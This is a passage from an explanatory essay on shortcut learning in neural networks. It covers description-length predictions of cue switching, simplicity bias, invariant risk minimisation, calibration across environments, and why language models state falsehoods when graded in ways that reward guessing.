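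Retraining after every label would take far too long, so researchers retrain at intervals that grow with the number of examples. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used such a scheme to encode the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. The network it used classified 99.5% of new digits correctly.

The result depends on the learner, because Alice and Bob already have the network's design and training procedure, and the total leaves out the bits needed to describe them. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a complete description of the data would have to include the learning algorithm as well. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the prequential total as the information in a dataset relative to a particular algorithm. The number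 of bits needed to learn a cue may therefore differ widely between networks.

The subtraction is also an approximation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and describes it as practically useful but not rigorous. Yang, Shi and colleagues supply part of the missing proof in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). They show that, under one condition, the average excess is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. They measure that length relative to all the weights the same procedure would produce from the same inputs with other possible labels.

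The condition is that the final network gives the training labels a high enough probability. It fails when a network fits its training data badly or memorises it so thoroughly that the weights nearly reveal the labels. No one can check the condition directly for a realistic network. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, three badly fitting networks had a negative excess, though a length cannot be negative. Even where the condition holds, the proof gives only an upper limit, so the method may overstate a model's complexity and misplace the predicted switching points.

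Yang and colleagues also trained 540 image classifiers and found that the excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. This supports using the excess as a measure of complexity. But their test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment did not test whether the networks with a low excess avoided shortcuts.

### The coloured-digit experiment

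Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below 5 and those of 5 or more. Each image could contain three cues. The first was the digit's shape, which was the robust cue. The second was colour. In one environment low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. The third was a watermark, a random pattern in the right-hand column of pixels. Each environment had its own set of patterns.

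The watermark identifies the environment, and therefore how to interpret the colour, but on its own it carries no information about the digit. To use it, a network has to memorise which environment each pattern belongs to, so the experimenters could make the cue more complex by adding patterns. The table gives the share of labels that each cue could predict in their two main tests.

| Cue | Shortcut test | Environment test |
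|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 100% | 85% |
| Colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Colour and watermark | no watermark | 100% |

In the shortcut test, 75% of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted the label fairly well even for a network that could not tell the environments apart. In the environment test, the images were split evenly and colour was useless without the watermark, which came in 50 patterns for each environment. The experimenters also gave 15% of the images the wrong label for their digit and chose the colour to match that label, so only colour and watermark together could predict every label.

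They first calculated where a perfect compressor would switch cues. For each cue, they scrambled everything else in the training images, so that a network could learn only from that cue, and estimated the network's description length by prequential coding. They then measured how many bits per label the network needed to encode the labels of ordinary test images. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since these are simpler and less accurate than finished ones. They predicted a switch at the number of examples where the candidate with the shortest total description length, counting both network and labels, began to use a different cue.

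They then trained ordinary networks on different numbers of images with all the cues present. To measure how much a network relied on a cue, they shuffled that cue among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the number of training images at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. As a second check, they tested the networks on images in which only one cue matched the label.

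The networks behaved largely as predicted. In the shortcut test, they relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In the environment test, their reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate number of examples, and with more examples they shifted to the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the tests that varied the amount of label noise, the balance between the environments and the number of watermark patterns.

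Marty and colleagues write in one figure caption that the switch to a cue comes earlier when the cue is more complex. This appears to be a slip, since their text and formula both imply that the switch comes later. In the cow example, adding 10,000 bits to the environment-reading model would delay the switch to it from 200,000 examples to 400,000.

The agreement is impressive because the predictions came from networks that had learned each cue separately, whereas the observed switches came from networks that could use either cue. It is weaker evidence about compression, because "description length" here measures how quickly the same type of network learns a cue. The results would look much the same if networks had no tendency to compress and just switched to a cue that is slower to learn once they had enough examples to learn it and it improved their performance. The test also used one small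 network design and simple images, because prequential coding requires training a new network for every point on the learning curve.

### Models that mix cues

Marty and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit. Their theory compares models that each use a separate set of features, so the ideal compressor drops one cue completely when it switches to another. The real networks switched gradually and used both cues near the switching point.

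Suppose the cow classifier could use the ground and the animal's shape together. This mixed model might take 1,200 bits to state and waste 0.01 bits per label, since the ground helps a little when the shape is unclear. It would need fewer bits in total than the robust model from 2,500 examples onwards, and fewer than the shortcut from about 4,600. The robust model needed 5,000 examples to beat the shortcut, so it would never have the lowest total. More data would reduce the classifier's reliance on the ground without ending it.

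Whether a robust range exists therefore depends on which models the learner can choose from. Marty and colleagues say their theory must next cover cues that are only partly predictive and that interact. Most real photographs contain such cues.

### Other explanations for the pull of simple cues

Researchers had noticed well before 2026 that networks favour simple cues, and had proposed several explanations that don't involve description length. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strong this simplicity bias can be. Their example is telling white swans from bears. Colour is the simpler cue but fails for polar bears, whereas a more complicated rule based on shape works in every case.

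In one study, researchers measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary between the two classes needs. A simple feature needs one cut-off, with one class above it and the other below. In a more complex feature, the classes alternate in bands, so seven bands need six cut-offs. When every feature predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest. Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, scrambling all the complex features did not change a network's answers.

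Four standard image networks also relied entirely on the digit when given pictures that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a 1 to a truck. One of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue. Such a network will be just as confident when the vehicle contradicts the digit.

Shah and colleagues also changed the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, and paired it with seven-band features that could predict all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and got everything right.

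Compression could still favour the simple feature even though the more accurate model was within reach, because a feature that predicts 95% of labels in this way leaves little information to encode. It determines the label in 90% of cases and does no better than chance on the other 10%, so the labels take an average of 0.1 bits each to encode. If a seven-band feature took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would not shorten the total description until there were more than 10,000 examples, even if a network could learn it alone from far fewer. The two findings are therefore compatible if the dataset is small enough relative to the extra description length. The networks' accuracy on their training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had evidently memorised most of the cases that the simple feature got wrong.

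Later, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defined the bias for small networks, because earlier studies had relied on artificial images in which it was obvious what counted as a feature. Most earlier proofs covered only data that a single straight boundary could separate. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) removed that restriction and proved that, when a two-layer network starts with very small weights, the units that matter soon line up in a few directions, however many units the network has.

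They also analysed data in which the label depends on whether two features agree. In that case the bias grew stronger late in training, although this part of the proof rests on an assumption they could check only by experiment. Features from the middle of training may therefore carry over to new tasks better than those from the end, and their tests on the joined pictures of digits and vehicles supported this. The number of examples stays the same throughout training, so Marty and colleagues' formula does not explain the change.

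Another explanation is that once a quickly learned cue handles most examples, little training signal remains for learning anything else. An example that the network already gets right with high confidence has little influence on the next adjustment. With two possible answers, the influence is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the right answer, so an example at 0.99 has a fiftieth of the influence of one at 0.5. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

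*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points on a plane. When a straight line could separate the two classes, the network used only the points' horizontal position. When the points were shifted slightly so that no straight line could separate the classes, it used both the horizontal and vertical positions. Longer training, a different optimiser and several forms of regularisation did not change the first result. But starvation is complete only when the shortcut fits every example. Examples that contradict the shortcut continue to influence training, which is why they dominated the loss in Barsbey and colleagues' networks.

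A more recent result combines the strength of a cue with its reliability. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with one core feature and one spurious feature, and finds that the spurious one dominates when

spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

Strength is the size of the feature's signal in the input, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature dominates if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, and at α = 0.75 it has to be more than twice as strong. In tests on artificial data, the change occurred at the predicted threshold. Unlike Marty and colleagues' formula, this formula does not include the number of examples. A developer who trusted it would try to weaken or balance the spurious cue and would not expect more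 data of the same kind to help.

### Which simple cue wins, and for which network

If several cues predict the label equally well, the compression formula's prediction also stops depending on the amount of data, and the network should always rely on the cue with the shortest description. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) had already tested a similar situation in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained networks on images in which the colour, size, shape and orientation of an object all matched the label, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed.

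Three very different types of network all relied on colour. One of them also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. To estimate the complexity of each cue, the experimenters looked for the smallest network that could learn to label the images by that cue with under 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks' reliance on the cues followed the same order, from simplest to most complex.

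Scimeca and colleagues explain the match by arguing that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. To support this, they disturbed the weights of networks they had trained to use shape, size or orientation, then retrained them on the images where all the cues agreed. The larger the disturbance, the more the networks shifted to using colour.

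They described the preference for simple cues as inborn, but later work has corrected this. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks with random weights. Networks built with ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, almost always produced simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with some other kinds of unit produced much more complex functions as the weights grew. Residual connections and layer normalisation, both components of modern networks, also biased networks towards simpler functions. The bias therefore results from common design choices, so designers can change it.

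Teney and colleagues tested this on a shortcut by placing handwritten digits beside a band of colour and training networks to predict a value that both the digit and the colour indicated. They could make a network favour more complex functions by multiplying the input to each unit by a constant. Networks learned the colour more easily with a small constant, learned the digit best with a medium one, and did worse on the digit again with a large one. The researchers added no data, so the number of examples at which a network gives up a shortcut must depend on its design. Marty and colleagues' formula allows for this because it measures description length relative to the learner, but this dependence means no one can calculate a switching point from the data alone.

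### A classifier that learned the language

Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial images. A recent one used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model already trained extensively on text. The experimenter fine-tuned it to distinguish passages of computer code with Spanish text from passages of English prose. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to tell them apart. When the model then classified Spanish prose and English code, it relied on the language.

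The experiment covered 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone, medical topics and false statements, in 663 pairs. Each feature received a single strength rating, like a chess player's, and the difference between two ratings predicted which feature the model would learn. The predictions were right for 92.4% of the pairs not used to set the ratings. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn something else that happened to accompany them in its training data.

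The experimenter also trained a much simpler classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. The probe's ratings depended mostly on how far each feature shifted that activity, and they agreed only moderately with the ratings from further training. Earlier training had evidently made some features more readily available than others, so it is hard to equate strength here with simplicity in any absolute sense. Marty and colleagues expect such an effect, because a model that has already learned part of a rule needs fewer additional bits to encode the rest.

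When the prompt told the model to distinguish code from prose, further training on the same passages produced a classifier that did so, but the instruction did not help the probe.

The experimenter also added passages that contradicted the stronger feature, and found that their number mattered rather than their share of the training data. The compression account implies something close to this. Stating which 100 examples are exceptions to a rule takes about 470 bits in a set of 1,000 and 810 bits in a set of 10,000, which is less than twice as many for a set ten times larger. If the exceptions also increase tenfold, to 1,000 in 10,000, stating them takes about 4,700 bits, ten times as many as in the original set.

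These results need independent confirmation. AI agents did much of the work. The experimenter put the chance that the overall account is correct at about 80%, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

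## The view that compression cannot tell which regularities will last

According to Marty and colleagues, more data can stop a learner from relying on a shortcut only if the robust rule is more accurate on the training source. On a third view, the learner lacks information about which regularities stay the same from one environment to another. A single pooled dataset does not contain that information, however well the learner compresses it.

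### Two regions and one pooled dataset

Suppose the developer collects equal numbers of photographs from two regions, A and B, and later uses her classifier in region C. Many of the animals are distant or half hidden, so their shape doesn't always identify them.

| | Region A | Region B | A and B pooled | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with label | 90% | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

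A learner limited to one feature and trained only on the pooled photographs will choose the background. Each label takes 0.72 bits to encode given the background and 0.81 bits given the shape, so using the background saves about 890 bits over 10,000 photographs and 89,000 over a million. In region C, the learner is right 10% of the time. Encoding the labels there with its 80% confidence takes about 2.1 bits each, more than twice as many as listing them without a model.

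Using both features does not help. If their errors are independent, the best combination on the pooled data always gives the answer the background suggests, with 92% confidence when the features agree and 57% when they disagree.

The pooled photographs could not have revealed the mistake. Suppose instead that the background agreed with the label 80% of the time in both regions, while the shape agreed 60% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The pooled photographs would have exactly the same statistics as before, but the background would now be the stable feature. Unless the pictures reveal the region, no calculation on the pooled data can identify the stable feature in both cases, because its input is the same in both. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that any single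 distribution has one fixed relationship between inputs and labels, so discovering a spurious correlation requires more than the training distribution.

Developers often discard the extra information themselves. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, whose digits originally came from different writers under different conditions. Its creators shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, which removed the evidence of which features were stable from writer to writer.

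Keeping the region labels is not enough either. A compressor that knows the region can predict each label from the background with 90% confidence in A and 70% in B. This reduces the code length to 0.68 bits per label and increases the background's advantage over shape to 0.14 bits. The data now show that the background is unstable, but the shortest description still uses it.

The developer could instead choose the feature with the best accuracy in its worst region. Here that would be shape, at 75% against 70% for the background. But if the background agreed with the label 80% of the time in region B, the developer would still choose the background. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the worst error across the training environments is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of their errors, so this method has the same basic weakness as ordinary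 training.

### Requiring one classifier to suit every environment

The two features do differ in one way the developer can check. A confidence of 75% is right for shape in both regions, but no single confidence is right for the background in both, since 80% is ten points too low in A and ten points too high in B.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds this kind of check into training. The learner must find a representation for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. A representation that keeps only the shape meets this requirement, but one that keeps only the background does not, because the best classifier would be more confident in A than in B.

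Arjovsky and colleagues connect this requirement to causes. In their main example, *X*₁ causes *Y*, which in turn causes *X*₂. The noise in *X*₁ and *Y* has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise added to *Y* to produce *X*₂ always has a variance of 1. A regression that predicts *Y* from both gives *X*₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, because the effect, *X*₂, tracks *Y* with less noise than the cause, *X*₁. A regression on *X*₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. It is also the only regression whose predictions would stay accurate if someone set *X*₂ to a million.

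Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so the practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ [errorₑ + λ × (slopeₑ)²]

The sum runs over the training environments. The slope is the rate at which the error in environment *e* would change if someone scaled all the model's outputs up slightly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a classifier trained with log loss, scaling the outputs is the same operation as temperature scaling, so the penalty is zero when the best temperature is 1 in every environment.

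Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this penalty can produce a model that does worse than ordinary training. They studied a simplified version of a coloured-digit task with two features, shape and colour. In one case, shape agreed with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agreed 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The squared-error loss in the test environment was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. A model whose predictions favoured neither label would score 0.5.

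All three models classified by shape, so they differed only in confidence. The practical version's outputs corresponded to probabilities of 98% when shape and colour agreed and 65% when they disagreed. In the test environment, it was right in only half of the cases where they agreed and 99% of those where they disagreed. The penalty did not detect this problem because it uses a single number per environment, so overconfidence on some examples can offset underconfidence on others.

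*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that IRM can often be expected to do no better than ordinary training. Under mild conditions, a solution that uses only unstable features satisfies IRM's requirement and has a lower training error than the best stable solution. Kamath and colleagues also point out that IRM is extremely sensitive to sampling. With 100 photographs per region, for example, chance alone would typically move the measured agreement of shape by about four percentage points, so a strict test for equality would reject the stable feature. They cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, combined with current models and data augmentation, matched the best specialised methods.

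### Calibration in every environment

Calibration is stricter than IRMv1's penalty because it must hold separately at each level of confidence. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proved that, in one setting, a classifier calibrated in enough environments uses no spurious features.

The theorem assumes that two classes occur in the same proportions in every environment and that the features follow a normal distribution within each class. The distribution of the stable features is the same in every environment, but the averages and covariances of the spurious ones differ. The classifier adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The theorem also requires the training environments to be in "general position", which roughly means that they differ from one another in enough independent ways. If there are *d* spurious features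 and more than 2*d* such environments, a classifier that is calibrated in all of them must give every spurious feature a weight of zero.

The proof turns calibration into a set of equations. In this setting, the log-odds of the label rise in a straight line with the classifier's total, and calibration requires the line to have the same slope in every environment *i*:

(*A* + *v*·μᵢ) / (*B* + *v*ᵀΣᵢ*v*) = *t*

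Here *v* is the vector of weights on the spurious features, and μᵢ and Σᵢ are the means and covariances of those features in environment *i*. *A* and *B* come from the stable features, so they are the same in every environment, as is *t*. If *v* is zero, the left side is the same in every environment. A nonzero *v* must satisfy a separate equation for each environment, and no such *v* exists when there are enough sufficiently different environments.

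Two environments can be too few to reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Suppose the feature's values are centred on +1 for cows and −1 for camels in region A, with a variance of 1, and on +2 and −2 in region B, with a variance of 2. The greater separation in region B exactly offsets the greater spread, so any given value is equally strong evidence in both regions, and a classifier that uses the feature can be calibrated in both. That classifier would be miscalibrated in a third region with centres of +3 and −3 and a variance of 1.

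Several things can go wrong outside these conditions:

- A thousand spurious features would require more than 2,000 environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) reduces the number for a different method by also comparing classes. With ten classes, it would need 101 environments instead of 1,001.
- Real environments may all share the same bias. If every farm in the training data puts yellow tags on its cows, the tag passes the test, though it will be no use on a farm without tags.
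- A change in how common the classes are can make a stable feature fail. If 90% of the animals in a region are cows, an animal that looks like a cow is one 96% of the time, while one that looks like a camel is a camel only 25% of the time.
- As with ECE on a single source, a model that always gives the overall frequency of cows passes the test wherever that frequency holds. *FAIRM* (2024) notes that calibration across groups measures only a model's bias in each, while prediction error also includes variance.

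The theorem also assumes unlimited data from each environment, so Wald and colleagues describe it as motivation for their practical methods, not a full justification.

Their experiments give those methods some support. Across 300 models they trained on coloured digits, average expected calibration error in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in a new environment where the colours were reversed. The correlation for IRMv1's penalty was −0.59. They also tested three ways of adjusting a trained model: recalibrating it on pooled data, recalibrating it to limit the worst error in any environment, and retraining its top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. The table gives accuracy in new environments for models that began with ordinary training.

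| Task | No adjustment | Pooled | Worst environment | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images, worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |

The satellite results fit the theory, because pooled recalibration barely helped and both methods that compared regions did better. The tumour results are less clear. Pooled recalibration accounted for half of the total gain without comparing hospitals, and the unadjusted model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across four training runs.

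### When a shortcut does harm

Comparing environments can show that a feature is unstable, but not whether using it will do harm. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) works out both conditions for a ridge-logistic model with one stable feature and one shortcut. The model weights the features and converts their weighted sum into a probability, and training penalises large weights.

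Li scores each feature by the share of examples where it agrees with the label minus the share where it disagrees. In the cow example, shape scores 0.5, while the background scores 0.8 in region A and 0.4 in region B, an average of 0.6. Li proves that the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the shortcut's average score in training is higher than the stable feature's. The classifier therefore follows the background here, however strong the penalty is. Because only the average matters, training on two regions with 80% agreement each would produce the same classifier as training on regions with 90% and 70%.

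The harm depends on the place of use:

extra error = (stable feature's score − shortcut's score in the new environment) / 2

In region C, the extra error is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65, because the shortcut is wrong 90% of the time and the stable feature 25% of the time. In a region where the background agrees with the label 85% of the time, the extra error is −0.1, so the shortcut beats the stable feature. Li's simulations kept the training conditions fixed and changed only the test environment, and the shortcut again did worse than the stable feature in some cases and better in others. A developer who has only training data can therefore detect the switch to a shortcut but can't tell whether it will matter.

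More data makes the switch more certain. If the learner picks whichever feature makes fewer errors in training, Li's bound gives at least a 71% chance of picking the background with 1,000 photographs and at least a 99.8% chance with 5,000.

When the stable feature is always right, the learner in Li's model makes no errors in any environment. It still gives some weight to a shortcut that helps on average, but always less than it gives the stable feature, so where the shortcut suggests the wrong answer, the learner only becomes less confident. The model is deliberately small, with two yes-or-no features that err independently, and Li does not offer it as a general account of shortcut learning.

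### Structure that a person supplies

Information about stability can also come from someone who knows the task. Puli and colleagues' method needs only one training environment if someone identifies the nuisance, the feature whose link to the label may change. In the pooled photographs, the developer could give each picture where background and label agree a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each of the others a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the weighted data, the background agrees with the label half the time, so it cannot predict the label on its own. The full method also has to remove features that mix the nuisance with the label, because these can still help predict the label after reweighting and mislead the model elsewhere. For chest X-rays, Puli and colleagues used the parts of the picture outside the lungs as the nuisance.

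A person's knowledge also matters when the data fit several rules equally well rather than favouring the wrong one, a problem researchers call underspecification. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, for instance, shape and position predicted the label equally well in training. Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, prove a related result for problems with a known symmetry. For example, renumbering the points of a network does not change which of them are connected. Two rules can both respect this symmetry and agree on every training example, yet disagree about a network that does not appear in the training data under any numbering. Knowing the symmetry therefore narrows the choice of rules but does not always leave only one.

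In their main experiment, the task was to determine whether a path exists between two points in a network. The researchers trained two models on 16,384 networks of eight points and tested them on networks of up to 24 points. One was a fully connected neural network, which received the whole table of connections as a list of numbers. The other was a graph neural network, in which every point repeatedly combines information from its neighbours using the same rule. The researchers also ran breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that visits the starting point's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, until it finds the target or runs out of points.

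| Method | Accuracy, 8 points | Accuracy, 24 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 97.8% | 73.1% |
| Graph neural network | 99.97% | 95.5% |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% |

The fully connected network had evidently learned something that worked for small networks but was not the general rule. The comparison is harsh, however, because the researchers padded every input to 24 points. If the eight real points always came first, the fully connected network had no chance to learn what the other 16 positions meant. Patel and Soltanalian say they chose this network to represent learning without structure, not as the strongest possible competitor.

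Another of their results shows that extra examples can nearly replace missing structure when the training and test cases come from the same source. In a problem with 32 noisy measurements, a learner that has to estimate the right linear formula from 1,000 examples has an expected error 3.3% higher than that of a solver that knows how the measurements arise. With 10,000 examples, the difference is 0.3%. Extra examples cannot replace the missing structure for the cow classifier in region C.

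### Can large and varied datasets supply the missing information?

Large models train on data from very many sources, so the data may already contain the differences needed to compare environments. A model shows causal confusion when it mistakes things that occur together for cause and effect. The debate over this problem depends largely on whether the data does contain these differences.

Suppose people wearing shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't, and the data do not record the weather. In a town where 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, they buy ice cream 77% of the time. In a town where only 20% of those days are sunny, they buy it 38% of the time. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns will predict about 58%, which is wrong for both. Adding data from the town where the model will be used changes the average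 but does not solve the problem.

A large network might solve this problem by inferring the weather from other data, such as sunscreen sales. The 90% and 25% figures then hold in both towns, so an unstable correlation has become a stable one. This is a good reply to the claim that varied data cannot help. But the network has to find the right hidden variable. If all the sunny days in the data fell in the school holidays, "sunny" and "holiday" would explain the sales equally well. Only data in which one occurs without the other could distinguish them.

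Variety also makes learning statistically harder when the learner has to compare environments explicitly. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) analyses REx, a method that penalises differences in a model's error between environments. When there are about as many environments as examples, each environment has so few examples that REx can fail with a probability that does not shrink as both numbers grow. A web crawl with millions of sources and a few pages from each is closer to this case than to one with two large regions.

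Another reply is that compression itself works against confounded rules. If ten things all depend on the sun, a model can describe them with ten links to one hidden variable, whereas linking every pair directly takes 45. A confounded rule such as "shorts lead to ice cream" therefore becomes relatively less efficient as a model accounts for more of the world, and a large enough learner should drop it.

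This argument is plausible where one cause leaves many traces in the data. It gives a learner a reason to represent the sun, but no reason to stop using shorts to predict ice cream sales when the weather is hidden, because shorts are still a useful clue. The clue becomes a problem when someone acts on it, because handing out shorts will not sell ice cream. The argument also does not apply to the two regions, where the background gives the shorter description at every sample size. Compression favors dropping a confounded rule only when the learner's data contain enough cases that the rule gets wrong.

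Text, unlike photographs, can directly describe which regularities are stable. People learn that smoking causes cancer mostly by reading, not by running trials, and a language model's training data include the same reports of experiments and explanations of why correlation is not causation. Two worlds with identical photographs could still have different books about them, so the argument from identical statistics does not rule out that a model could learn from text which regularities will last.

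How reliably models apply information from their training text is still an open question. In the number game, GPT-4o largely failed to use what it had learned in training until a prompt supplied lists or worked examples. Sarridis and colleagues found that larger and better-selected datasets helped image models handle misleading backgrounds, but the variety of the data may not have been the reason.

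## The view that overconfidence comes from training and grading

According to a fourth view, overconfidence has causes separate from the features a model uses. A classifier that relies on the background can be perfectly calibrated on data from its training source, while one that judges animals by their shape can be overconfident on the same data. The causes include how developers train networks and how they test language models. Most of the tests used to compare language models give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for admitting doubt.

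### Confidence keeps rising after the last training error

Suppose a network classifies by shape alone and already labels every training picture correctly. It can still lower its log loss, which training minimises, by becoming more confident. Larger weights are enough to raise its confidence. Doubling the raw scores, which is the reverse of temperature scaling, squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.988.

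If the network is right about 90% of new pictures, its loss on them goes the other way.

| Confidence | Log loss, training pictures | Log loss, new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 |

Guo and colleagues identified this effect in 2017 in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its log loss on new photographs rose even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks with a weaker penalty on large weights.

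Another cause of overconfidence affects inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network built with ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero, divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) shows that multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the network's raw scores change in proportion to the input's size.

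Suppose a classifier's score for "cow" exceeds its score for "camel" by 0.5 for each unit of distance from the training data. Its confidence in "cow" is then 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, though the input looks no more like a cow. Hein and his co-authors proved that, under mild conditions, confidence approaches 100% in this way for almost every input. Temperature scaling only increases the distance at which this happens. The theorem matters less for photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so a picture can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. Training networks on images of noise as well, and penalizing confident answers on those images, partly remedied the problem.

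Later work showed that large networks are not always overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that some of the newest and most accurate image models were also among the best calibrated, and that a network's design strongly affected its calibration. Language models are mostly well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict a huge body of text.

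*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why log loss favours calibration during pretraining. If a model gave too much probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so successful training should remove the error. Language models get this correction because they cannot predict all of their training text perfectly, whereas an image classifier that has fitted every label does not.

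### Why a calibrated language model states falsehoods

This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, but a reader sees only the text. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The spread suggests the model gave none of these dates a high probability, yet each answer on its own reads like a fact.

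Their main theorem links producing errors to failing to recognise them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and the other half are wrong ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible wrong statements. The theorem is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − *V*/*E* − δ

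Here *V* is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and in the training data.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a model can make on the test, accepting wrong statements and rejecting valid ones. Each wrong statement it accepts has a probability above 1/*E*, so a model that accepts 30% of all wrong statements must write wrong ones at least 30% of the time. The statements it rejects each have a probability of at most 1/*E*, and a calibrated model writes statements from this group as often as they occur in the training data. Valid statements can make up only a small share of what it writes from this group, because each has such a low probability, so the rest must be wrong. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

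Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny. No rule connects people to their birthdays, so a model can learn them only from its training text. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a collection are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday has not appeared at all. A calibrated model gives birthdays for such people about as often, and it has to guess the dates.

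The exact bound also subtracts an allowance for sampling error of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. A 20% share therefore guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

The other three views explain little about such errors, because structural abstraction cannot supply a missing birthday. The theorem also covers errors that abstraction could fix. A model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun came much earlier. If both endings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a further cause, and limited memory can also force errors.

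False statements are still not inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a correct database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, though it would not be a calibrated model of its training text. The next stage of training could therefore remove many falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how models are graded.

### How grading rewards guessing

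Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help a model's score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a passable answer that contains false claims.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a probability *c* of being right, the expected score for answering is

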